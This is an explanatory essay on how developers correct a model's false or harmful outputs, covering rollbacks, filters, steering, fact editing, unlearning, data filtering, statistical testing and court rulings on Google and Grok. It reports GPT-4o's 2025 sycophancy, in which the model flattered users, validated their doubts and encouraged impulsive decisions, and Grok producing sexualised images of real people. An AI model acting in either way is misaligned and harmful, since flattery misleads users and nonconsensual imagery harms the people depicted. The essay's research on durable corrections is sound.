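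A rollback replaces the current model with an older one. Its main advantage is that engineers can fix a problem without first understanding its cause, provided the older version did not have the same problem.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.

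OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. It was still investigating afterwards, but its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

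The rollback also removed the update's improvements, including work on memory and fresher data. That was sensible for a fault that affected conversations on every subject, but a rollback would be a strange way to correct one statement about one roofer. It might not work, since the older model may have learned from the same newspaper article. It could also bring back false claims about other people that the newer version no longer made.

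### Control without a cure

These tools make it hard for a company that hosts a model to claim that it could not intervene. Each answer passes through the company's software before anyone reads it, so the company can at least block a name. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within a day of recognising the model's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

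The company may truthfully say that it cannot prevent every false answer, but that does not explain why it let through the 190 that a classifier would have caught. It may also say that the filter blocks too much true speech. This can be a good argument that using the filter would be unreasonable, but in making it the company concedes that it could have used the filter. A developer can more convincingly claim that it cannot correct weights that other people have downloaded.

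However, a filter does not change the model's weights, so the accusation can return wherever the filter is missing. For example, Willison (2024) noted that the blocked names affected only OpenAI's consumer apps, and not software that used the models through its API, the connection it sells to other companies. In the roofer's case, a classifier in the developer's own chatbot would stop 114 of that chatbot's 120 false answers a year. Customers would still read the other 6, along with 60 from the home-repair app and 20 from the trade directory, for a total of 86.

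For libel, suppression may be enough while it lasts, since a sentence that nobody reads does not damage anyone's reputation. It does less for someone who objects to the company holding the information at all. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert whose name also stopped ChatGPT, had written about using European data protection law to have his data deleted. Techdirt infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. If so, the block kept ChatGPT from discussing him but removed nothing about him from the weights. Trying to remove that information would require changing the model, for example through unlearning.

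## Corrections inside the model: steering, editing, unlearning and retraining

Filters and instructions leave the model unchanged, but a developer can also intervene inside it, by steering its internal activity while it writes or by changing its weights through editing, unlearning or retraining. All of these require access to the model's internals, which the home-repair app does not have.

Which correction might work depends on why the model generates the accusation against the roofer. It may have learned the newspaper's mistake during training and now repeats it like any other fact. Or its training data may have contained nothing about him, and it generates a story common in text about bad roofers. The developer has to find out which, because a method that removes a learned claim may not prevent a made-up one.

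### Steering

As a model processes a token, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Many behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in these activations. Shifting the activations in that direction makes the behaviour more likely, and shifting them the opposite way makes it less likely.

To find the direction, engineers run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as answers that invent facts and answers that admit uncertainty. They record the activations at one layer, average them over each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, v. While the model writes an answer, the software adds a multiple of v to that layer's activations, h:

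h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a positive α strengthens the behaviour while a negative one weakens it. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) on the inventive answers and (1, 2) on the cautious ones. Then v is (2, −1). If the activations at some point in an answer are (2, 2) and α is −0.5, the software changes them to (1, 2.5), which is closer to the cautious average. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the company can turn it on or off at once.

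The first versions of this method used a single pair of texts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over many pairs, each showing the desired behaviour and its opposite, so that the quirks of any one pair would matter less. But *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets of texts can still differ in unintended ways, such as length or format. If the inventive answers are also longer, subtracting the vector may just make the model's answers shorter.

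Anthropic's 2025 persona-vector experiments largely automated the method, so engineers need only describe a trait in ordinary language. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same procedure, combines 20 prompts with five wordings of an instruction telling the model to show the trait. The original experiments covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026). Adding a trait's vector induced the trait, and subtracting the vector suppressed it. The vectors also predicted how fine-tuning on narrow data would change a model's character.

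A later variant, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the vector supplies the trait during training, training does not need to build it into the weights. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models, using fine-tuning data that encourages hallucination or sycophancy. After fine-tuning without steering, the models scored between 89% and 100% on the trait in question. Even with the strongest steering, they scored at least 70% for hallucination.

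The same steering had a much larger effect on compliance with harmful requests, which the researchers had not targeted. On one model, the success rate of such requests in a standard safety test fell from 72% to 4%, perhaps partly because the fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals and the steering counteracted this. On another model, steering against sycophancy raised the rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects. Each figure comes from a single run, which makes the smaller changes doubtful, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 72% to 4%.

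Side effects of this kind are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours changed 67 behaviours in three models. Between a third and a half of the pairs they tested showed a significant effect. The typical effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, though steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. The effects could also be lopsided. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

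Without steering the model, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted in 68% to 78% of cases whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. A developer can therefore learn a lot about the likely damage in advance, which makes it harder to call that damage unforeseeable.

An ordinary written instruction may work better than steering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including instructions and fine-tuning, on two fairly small models. On the smaller one, the subtraction method raised the target behaviour by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.26. A short instruction raised the behaviour by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. Some more elaborate steering methods had a stronger effect than the instruction, but they all caused more side effects overall. The advantage of steering is that engineers can adjust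 its strength continuously, which they cannot do with an instruction.

Steering can have side effects in larger models too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering a 70-billion-parameter model towards honesty lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by 16 points. The method was supposed to intervene only when the activations looked dishonest, but in this model the activations for neutral text looked dishonest too. The same method did little damage when it steered towards compassion.

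Steering is probably the wrong tool for the roofer's case. Subtracting a hallucination vector might usefully reduce invented accusations against everybody. But if the model learned about the conviction from a newspaper, it is repeating its training data correctly, and a vector that discourages invention may not remove the accusation.

### Editing one fact

If the model has learned a particular falsehood, the developer can try to overwrite it. The best-known early method, ROME (rank-one model editing, 2022), treats a matrix of weights as a lookup table. The matrix's input, or key, represents a subject such as the roofer, and its output, or value, represents what the model associates with him.

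*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the steps. Engineers first record the key k* that reaches the matrix W when the model processes the subject's name. They then search for a value z* that would make the model write the new fact. Finally, they add a matrix Δ to the weights so that the old key produces the new value:

(W + Δ)k* ≈ z*

Δ has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. In the simplest version, the column is the difference between the new value and the old one, and the row is the key k* divided by its squared length. The edit then doesn't change the output for an input at right angles to k*, but an input that partly overlaps with k* receives part of the correction. ROME's actual formula reduces the effect on other common inputs but does not eliminate it.

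This overlap could matter a great deal to the roofer, because he shares his name with a man who was convicted. If the key depends mostly on the name, the edit may remove the conviction from the model's answers about both men. The method also works the same way whether the new answer is true or false. Researchers usually test it by replacing a true answer with a false one, such as France with England, and a developer who believed a dishonest complaint could erase a real conviction just as easily.

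*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, describes it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not a practical method for large-scale use. ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit to "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle," the model may still complete a sentence that starts with the Space Needle as it did before. So a developer who corrected the answer to "Has this roofer been convicted of fraud?" might need a second edit to correct the answer to "Which local roofers have been convicted of fraud?"

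Later researchers tested whether editing one fact also changes related facts. Their main benchmark, RippleEdits, appeared in 2023, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates several of the benchmark's tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The table combines that example with scores from *SUIT* (2025), which tested three methods on 100 separate edits about well-known subjects. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can make many edits at once, and AlphaEdit and SUIT are newer methods.

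| Test | Example after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Whose sibling is the new sibling? | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Facts about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Indirect description | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Another name for the subject | Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | 13% | 100% | 100% |
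| Unrelated fact about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The newer methods handle other names perfectly, but all three methods score zero when the question describes the subject indirectly. The design of the test may partly explain this. Even so, someone who checks an edit only by asking about the roofer by name could miss the failure, and a customer may well ask about the owner of a particular roofing company. The last row is also worrying, because the roofer would not want a correction about his criminal record to change the model's answer about where he works.

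In the original RippleEdits study, stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the model's weights. That supports putting a correction in the instructions, at least while the company controls what the model reads.

A developer who edited the weights after every complaint would also have to worry about the edits accumulating. Even some single ROME edits made a model stop working properly. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced this to irregularities in the software and avoided it with a corrected version. Edits can also leave a recognisable pattern in the weights, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layers. This could help a court or an auditor confirm that a developer made a promised correction, but it could also help someone undo it.

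### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text, without the expense of training a new one. Engineers put the unwanted text in a forget set and a sample of other text in a retain set. In the roofer's case, the forget set might contain the mistaken article and the retain set accurate articles about both men.

Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model predicts a text badly. If the model gives a text probability p, the loss is −log p. The most direct form of unlearning raises the loss on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set, by minimising

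L = L(retain) − λL(forget)

where λ sets the balance between the two. The difficulty is that the loss on the forget set has no upper limit. It is about 3.9 when p is 2% and about 8.5 when p is 0.02%, and training can keep pushing it up long after the model has stopped producing the text. The continued changes eventually damage weights that other answers depend on.

Negative preference optimisation, which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the push fade as it succeeds. It compares p, the current probability of an unwanted answer, with p₀, its probability before unlearning, and minimises

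(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The number β controls how quickly the push fades. If β is 1, the push starts at the same strength as in the direct method, then drops to about 18% of that strength once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to about 2% once it is a hundredth as likely. Engineers usually add a term for the retain set.

To measure whether unlearning works, researchers need to know how a model would behave if it had never seen the data. TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, makes this possible with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one model on all 4,000 pairs and another on only the pairs about authors the first model is supposed to remember. They then apply unlearning to the first model and compare it with the second. None of the methods in the original study produced a convincingly close match, even when the model had to forget only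 two authors. A later method, negative preference optimisation, did much better and gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the authors.

MUSE, another benchmark from 2024, tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most could at least partly stop a model from reciting the texts or answering questions about them. But all but one left strong evidence of whether a text had been in the training data, and the methods often damaged the model's general abilities. They also worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, which is a serious weakness for a company that receives complaints every day.

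A third benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The method that accompanied it, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random vector while preserving its activations on the retain set. Low scores can mean that unlearning worked, but a model can score above chance without knowing the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

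Several recent experiments suggest that unlearning suppresses a model's knowledge without removing it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used the unlearning method RMU to suppress biology in a small model, then trained it further on a mixture that included biology. The model returned to its original level after 50 training steps, while a model trained without articles on biology or related sciences needed 350.

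Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that medical knowledge is harder to restore when medical material is removed before training than when the knowledge is removed afterwards with RMU, an unlearning method. This gap widens as models grow. Their largest model needed only a thirteenth as much text to regain the knowledge after RMU as it did after filtering.

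Further training can bring suppressed material back even if nobody intends it. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, another method that scrambles activations on unwanted topics, and found that it quickly lost its effect when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Compression can also bring material back, because companies often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, and the rounding may erase the small changes that unlearning made.

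If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, it can repeat its tests after every update. The trade directory has a harder task if it downloads a version after the developer has used unlearning to remove the false conviction, then fine-tunes it on descriptions of local tradespeople and compresses it to save money. Those changes may bring the accusation back, even though both companies acted sensibly and neither wanted it to return.

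### Retraining without the data

The surest way to remove an article from a model is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch, because an article the developer never used cannot have influenced the weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that researchers therefore often call retraining the "gold standard", but that it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models.

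A developer could not retrain after each of 50,000 complaints a year, but it could address them together in its next model. Each correction would then add fairly little cost, because the developer was going to train a new model anyway. The main drawback is the delay. California's privacy law, for example, gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, with a possible extension to 90. A roofer who waited six months for the next model would lose another $100,000 if nobody filtered the answers in the meantime.

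Some methods, which Bogen and colleagues call structural removal, require preparation but reduce the amount of retraining. In one early design, the developer divides the training data among several models and combines their predictions. If there are 20 equal parts, removing an article means retraining only the model trained on it, which takes about 5% of the computation of full retraining. The other models never learned from the article, so the guarantee is as strong as with full retraining. But a developer cannot add this structure to a finished model, and each model learns less because it is trained on only part of the data. Developers rarely use this design for large language models.

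Retraining also depends on finding every copy of the material. The newspaper's mistake may have spread to a discussion forum, a business directory and an archive of old web pages. A search for the roofer's name would find most of these copies, but also every article about his namesake, so someone would have to decide which to remove.

### Removing data, suppressing outputs and satisfying the law

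Even if the developer deletes every copy, the next model may still repeat the accusation against the roofer. Bogen and colleagues argue that people who discuss unlearning tend to mix up removing data from a model, stopping it from producing certain outputs and satisfying a legal duty, although achieving one does not guarantee the others.

Their clearest example of removing data without suppressing the output is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It could still draw Mickey Mouse, because people had openly licensed their own photographs from places such as Disney World. Similarly, a model that has learned how phone numbers look might produce a particular person's number after the developer has deleted every record of it. A model that has read thousands of stories about dishonest builders can invent one about the roofer without having seen his name.

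A retrained model can still repeat the accusation if a user pastes the mistaken newspaper article into a conversation or the chatbot finds it on the web.

Suppression has the opposite limitation, since it can leave the information in place. An output filter may even need its own record of the accusation to recognise it.

The legal requirements depend on the claim. Suppression may be enough for the roofer's libel claim. A right to have personal data deleted may cover the training data even if the model never mentions the person, although lawyers still disagree about whether the European right applies to a trained model. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed Google to comply with a request under that right by hiding search results in EU countries, without deleting them everywhere.

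Copyright is harder still because there is no simple formula for deciding when two works are too similar, and a parody may be lawful where a close copy is not. A developer that used unlearning to remove all cartoon mice from its model would prevent many lawful drawings and might still fail to prevent an unlawful one.

Bogen and colleagues doubted that the technology would improve much soon. Later experiments give some reason to be less pessimistic about removing a broad subject durably, but they do not weaken the main argument that, however well a developer removes an article, the model can still combine other things it has learned into the same false sentence.

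### Leaving material out from the start

Removing knowledge from a model is difficult, but a developer can avoid the problem by keeping the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. They first searched for documents that contained several terms from a list. More than 90% of documents did not match and were kept. A classifier then checked the rest to determine which to remove.

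The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training required, and the filtering took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The researchers nevertheless saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training could withstand.

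Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier caught 98% of the relevant documents, but that only 44% of those it flagged were relevant. So many false positives may be tolerable when filtering text about viruses, because plenty of similar material remains. They would be less tolerable in a filter for accusations against individuals, which could remove a large amount of accurate reporting about crime.

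Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. A history article could lose a sentence about surgery and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but they also did slightly worse in biology. Filtering worked better on larger models, although even the largest was tiny by commercial standards.

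None of this stops a model from using information somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered the biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Filtering the newspaper article out of the training data would therefore help the roofer only if the chatbot didn't look the article up.

Filtering also works better for topics than for individuals, because a developer rarely knows before training whom a model will defame. But the developer can use complaints about one model to clean the training data for the next, which could help the roofer. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that keyword filters can easily remove particular facts or historical events. One risk is that a politician who really was convicted of a crime could ask for the same filtering as the roofer.

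### Keeping knowledge in removable weights

Filtering works poorly if the developer fails to recognise some of the material. Shilov and colleagues instead tried selective gradient masking, which trains the model on all the data and keeps what it learns about one subject in a separate set of weights that the developer can then delete.

Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the subject, say biology. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, the software updates only the reserved weights. When it trains on text clearly labelled as something else, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

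The method works surprisingly well when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those weights too. The researchers measured this in a separate experiment on removing Spanish from a model that had learned English and Spanish. The data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% as many. Among the models they tested, larger ones had less of this leakage.

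In the main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and then removed biology. At any level of general ability, the model had less knowledge of biology than the filtered models. It was also as hard to retrain as the most strictly filtered one, needing 92 million tokens of biology to recover, compared with 13 million after RMU. The method required about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability, which would add $5 million to $6 million to a $100 million training run.

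One training run also yields two models, one with knowledge of the subject and one without, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each. A developer could offer the complete version to trusted biologists and publish the other.

These models were thousands of times smaller than today's largest, and the researchers judged success mostly by how well the models predicted text, so nobody yet knows how the method would perform in a commercial chatbot. The developer must also choose the subject before training, and cannot reserve weights for every roofer. It might reserve some for a whole category, such as criminal accusations against private individuals, but these experiments did not test that. Deleting those weights would also remove true accusations, and might not stop the model from inventing new ones.

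Since the methods work at different speeds, the developer can use more than one. It can block the accusation against the roofer immediately, try an edit or unlearning within days, and leave the mistaken article out of the training data for its next model. The table compares the methods for a large model whose weights the company controls. The times are rough estimates and exclude the testing that should follow.

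| Method | Time | Cost | Precision | Durability | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Hours to days to build; instant to switch on or off | Low | Good for general behaviours, poor for single facts | Lasts only while the software applies it | Changes in other behaviours, including refusals; less fluent answers |
| Editing | Minutes to hours per fact | Low | Aims at one fact, but may miss indirect questions | Lasts in that copy, but later training may change it | Errors in other facts about the same subject; damage from many edits |
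| Unlearning | Hours to days | Low to moderate | Moderate; related knowledge may suffer | Often weak after further training or compression | Loss of general ability, especially after repeated requests |
| Retraining without the data | Usually months | Very high alone; much lower as part of a planned new model | Exact for the deleted text, uncertain for outputs | High, unless the material returns through a prompt or source | Loss of useful text deleted with the rest |
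| Filtering before training | Days of filtering, then a full training run | Under 1% of training computation in *Deep Ignorance* | Good for broad subjects, poor for individuals | High, with the same exception | Loss of harmless text and some nearby knowledge |
| Removable weights | Prepared before training; instant to delete | About 5% to 6% more computation in a small model | Good for a subject chosen in advance | About as high as filtering in a small model | Slightly weaker general performance |

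## Judging whether the developer did enough

Suppose the developer puts a classifier on its chatbot and tells the roofer that the problem is fixed. He asks the chatbot about himself and gets a harmless answer. This proves very little, because he had a 98% chance of getting a harmless answer even before the correction. A court has to find out whether the correction worked and, if some false answers remain, whether the developer should have spent more to prevent them.

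### How many answers to test

If each answer has a probability p of containing the accusation, and answers are independent, the probability that n answers are all harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of answers contain the accusation, the probability that 149 answers are all harmless is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 5%, so testing 149 answers gives a 95% chance of seeing the accusation at least once. A developer that changed nothing and then tested 50 answers would have a 36% chance of not seeing it at all.

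The same formula shows what a developer can conclude if a test finds no accusations after a correction. Suppose the developer tests 300 answers and finds none. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen only 5% of the time, so the rate is probably below 1%. But 1% of 10,000 answers is still 100 false answers a year, half as many as before. The table does the same calculation for tests of other sizes. The second column is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers tested.

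| Answers tested, all harmless | The true rate is probably below | False answers a year could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 149 | 2% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The classifier in the roofer's case lets through 10 false answers in 10,000, or 0.1%. A test of 300 answers would miss all of them about 74% of the time. The developer could then truthfully report that the test found no false answers, even though ten customers a year would still read that the roofer is a criminal.

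Generating 3,000 answers at one cent each costs only $30, but an employee who reads two a minute would need 25 hours to read them all. A program can do most of the reading, as long as it isn't the classifier that already filters the chatbot's answers. That classifier would miss the same wordings in the test that it misses in use, so the correction would look perfect even if bad answers were still getting through.

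Small tests are also bad at showing improvement. If the developer finds six accusations in 300 answers before a correction and three afterwards, it may say it has halved the problem. But if the correction had done nothing, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding three or fewer.

### Which questions to ask

These figures hold only for the kind of question the developer asks. Suppose 9,000 customers a year ask about the roofer by name and 1,000 ask about "the owner" of his company. If the correction always works when they use his name but never when they don't, the chatbot still gives 20 false answers a year. An employee who always types the name would never see one. This could easily happen after an edit to the weights, since the three editing methods that *SUIT* tested all scored zero on indirect descriptions.

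The best source of test questions is the company's own logs, which show what customers ask and how often. The developer can add misspellings, other languages and follow-up questions. It should also test the finished product with its usual instructions, search tool and filter, because a correction that works on the model alone may fail once the chatbot reads the mistaken newspaper article. The home-repair app and the trade directory need their own tests for the same reason.

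Some of the questions should test whether the correction has spoiled harmless answers. If the chatbot no longer gives the roofer's opening hours, or no longer mentions the conviction of the man who shares his name, the developer has stopped the accusation but also blocked accurate answers. A count of false answers would not include that loss.

The developer has to repeat the test whenever it updates the model, the instructions or the search tool, since further training or compression can bring an accusation back. At a cent an answer, testing 300 answers for each of 50,000 confirmed complaints would cost $150,000 per update, and testing 3,000 for each would cost $1.5 million. A developer might reasonably run the 300-answer test for every complaint and keep the 3,000-answer test for accusations that were especially frequent or damaging.

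The developer should also keep its test results. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), two lawyers at White & Case advise companies to log prompts, outputs and moderation decisions as evidence of good faith. They also predict that courts will treat a failure to act after notice as evidence of reckless disregard. The *Starbuck* ruling seven months later was consistent with that prediction. A log may also help claimants by showing that the developer found the accusation in its own tests and released the update anyway.

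### Munich on the risk of repetition

Under German law, a claimant seeking a court order against a statement must show a risk that the defendant will repeat it. By the time of the Munich judgment, the search that had produced overviews linking the publishers to a scam was producing different ones. Google argued that machine learning had revised the text, that the company had therefore met any duty to check, and that no risk of repetition remained.

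LG München I accepted that the offending overviews were not currently appearing but held that the risk of repetition remained, for two reasons. Google had not given the publishers an undertaking, a promise to pay a penalty if it repeated the statements. And by Google's own account, nobody could be certain that its algorithms would not display the statements again.

The court was right to give little weight to the new text. The same search had produced two different overviews within six days in January, before anyone complained, so a third version did not show that Google had corrected anything. Google said it had revised the overview through machine learning, but the court found that Google had never compared the overview with its sources.

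Certainty is a very demanding standard, however, because no number of clean tests can prove that a model will never produce a given sentence. Testing alone therefore can't remove the risk while the model exists. The company can instead remove the risk by signing the undertaking. Suppose the penalty is €5,000 for each repetition. If the company expects ten repetitions a year, it can expect to pay about €50,000 a year, but if its correction is complete, it will pay nothing. The company usually knows far more about the correction than the claimant does, so its willingness to sign is useful evidence that the correction works.

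### The Dutch order against Grok

Two months earlier, a judge in the Netherlands had looked much more closely at a company's corrections. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit pictures with Grok, and many used it to undress real people in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

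X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and announced technical measures on 14 January. Two days later, the Guardian reported that it could still make videos in which real women stripped to bikinis. xAI says it strengthened its safeguards on 4 January for images of children and by 20 January for images of real adults.

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and X on 4 February and sued after receiving no reply. In March the companies' lawyers answered that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted such images. They met Offlimits on 9 March and asked for the account, tool, exact prompts, dates and results of its tests. Offlimits sent examples two days later.

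In Amsterdam District Court (2026), a judgment of 26 March, both sides agreed that the companies should prevent these images but disagreed about whether the companies had done enough. The judge decided that the companies hadn't shown that they had, and was particularly unimpressed by four things.

- The companies said it was impossible to make sexual images of children with Grok, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance.
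- Their measures applied to Grok on X and on its website, but apparently not to the separate Grok app.
- On 9 March, Offlimits had still been able to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok had not checked whether he consented.
- The companies had repeated Offlimits's prompts and said that Grok on X refused them. They admitted that they had not tested prompts that gave a child's age, because this was illegal.

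The judge wrote that Offlimits made its video on the same day as the companies' categorical denial, and *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) repeats this. But the judgment's summary of the facts dates the denial letter to 6 March, so the two were probably three days apart. This hardly helps the companies, since they said their safeguards had been in place since January.

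The judge's treatment of the repeated prompts makes statistical sense. Although one successful attempt proves that a system can produce an image, a single refusal is very weak evidence that it can't. If Grok complied with a prompt one time in five, a company that tried it once would see a refusal 80% of the time. The judgment does not report how often the companies tried each prompt. They also tested Grok on X rather than in the app, so their test could not remove doubts about the app.

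The legal obstacle to testing is a stronger argument for the companies. A company shouldn't have to commit a crime to prove that its product can't be used to commit one. But part of xAI's protection was a filter that rejects certain requests before Grok makes an image. xAI could probably have tested that filter on written requests with the image generator disconnected. Telling the court how many requests the filter rejected would have been better evidence than a bare assertion.

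The companies also argued that users make the images and Grok is only a tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the appropriate party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them. A court can therefore order a company to act because it is able to intervene, even if that ability does not make the company liable for damages. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) gives more weight to fault, and summarises the court as finding that the companies contributed to illegal behaviour by not having enough safeguards. The judgment supports both readings, because the judge also thought it plausible that the companies were contributing culpably to a harmful climate online.

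The order prohibits xAI from generating sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. xAI must also explain in writing how it has complied. It faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. Separate orders prohibit the X companies from offering Grok on X while the breaches continue, with the same penalties. The judge remarked that the companies would have nothing to pay if, as they claimed, the images were impossible to make.

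Read literally, the order could put xAI in breach for the day over a single image, however good its filter was. This seems harsh, since nobody can make such a system perfect. But xAI can comply by stopping Grok from editing pictures of people altogether, just as a chatbot company can block a name. The order may therefore make xAI choose between paying penalties and withdrawing a feature with many harmless uses. The judge did not discuss the loss of those uses, though few people would want it given much weight when images of this kind are involved.

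### Forty-eight hours under the Take It Down Act

Some laws specify how quickly a company must act. The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic AI fakes. A covered platform must remove such an image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

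The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes the definition of a covered platform, which includes services open to the public that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, and services whose regular business includes publishing, hosting or making available nonconsensual intimate images. Small companies are not exempt. The definition excludes services that consist mainly of material the provider selects, but the National Law Review warns that it may be hard to decide which content is "primary" and which features are "incidental".

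X is fairly clearly a forum, so a victim can ask it to remove a fake that Grok has posted there. An ordinary chatbot that shows an image to one user looks much less like one. The definition refers to websites, online services and apps, so if each one counts separately, Grok's own website could fall outside the Act even though X falls inside. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the FTC warned twelve sites that use AI to undress people in photographs. In its template letter, the FTC tells each site that staff have reason to believe it is a covered platform. This reading is plausible for a site that exists to make such images, but so far the FTC has only issued warnings based on it.

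A company with a general image generator might argue that it is not a forum for user-generated content because its model makes the images. That argument would make it harder for the company to claim immunity under section 230, which applies only if someone else made the images.

The 48-hour deadline suits a host because deleting a file takes seconds and the rest of the time is for checking the request. It isn't a guide to how quickly a developer should change a model. If a generator makes a new fake of the same woman in a different pose, she has to send another request because the new image isn't an identical copy of the old one. The Act doesn't cover the roofer's complaint, which is about words rather than images.

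European law is more flexible. To keep its safe harbour under the Digital Services Act, a host must act "expeditiously", which the Act doesn't define in hours. For a chatbot, a court could expect some corrections sooner than others. The roofer loses about $548 a day, so a 48-hour check of his complaint costs him about $1,100 and a week-long one about $3,800. A slow permanent correction, such as leaving the newspaper article out of the next model's training data, is much easier to excuse if the company has already put a temporary one in place.

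### Keeping an accusation from returning

A duty to remove something once does little if the model can write it again. The roofer needs a stay-down duty, which requires the company to prevent the same material from reappearing. Such duties can conflict with a long-standing EU rule that prohibits governments and courts from making intermediaries monitor everything they carry for signs of illegal activity.

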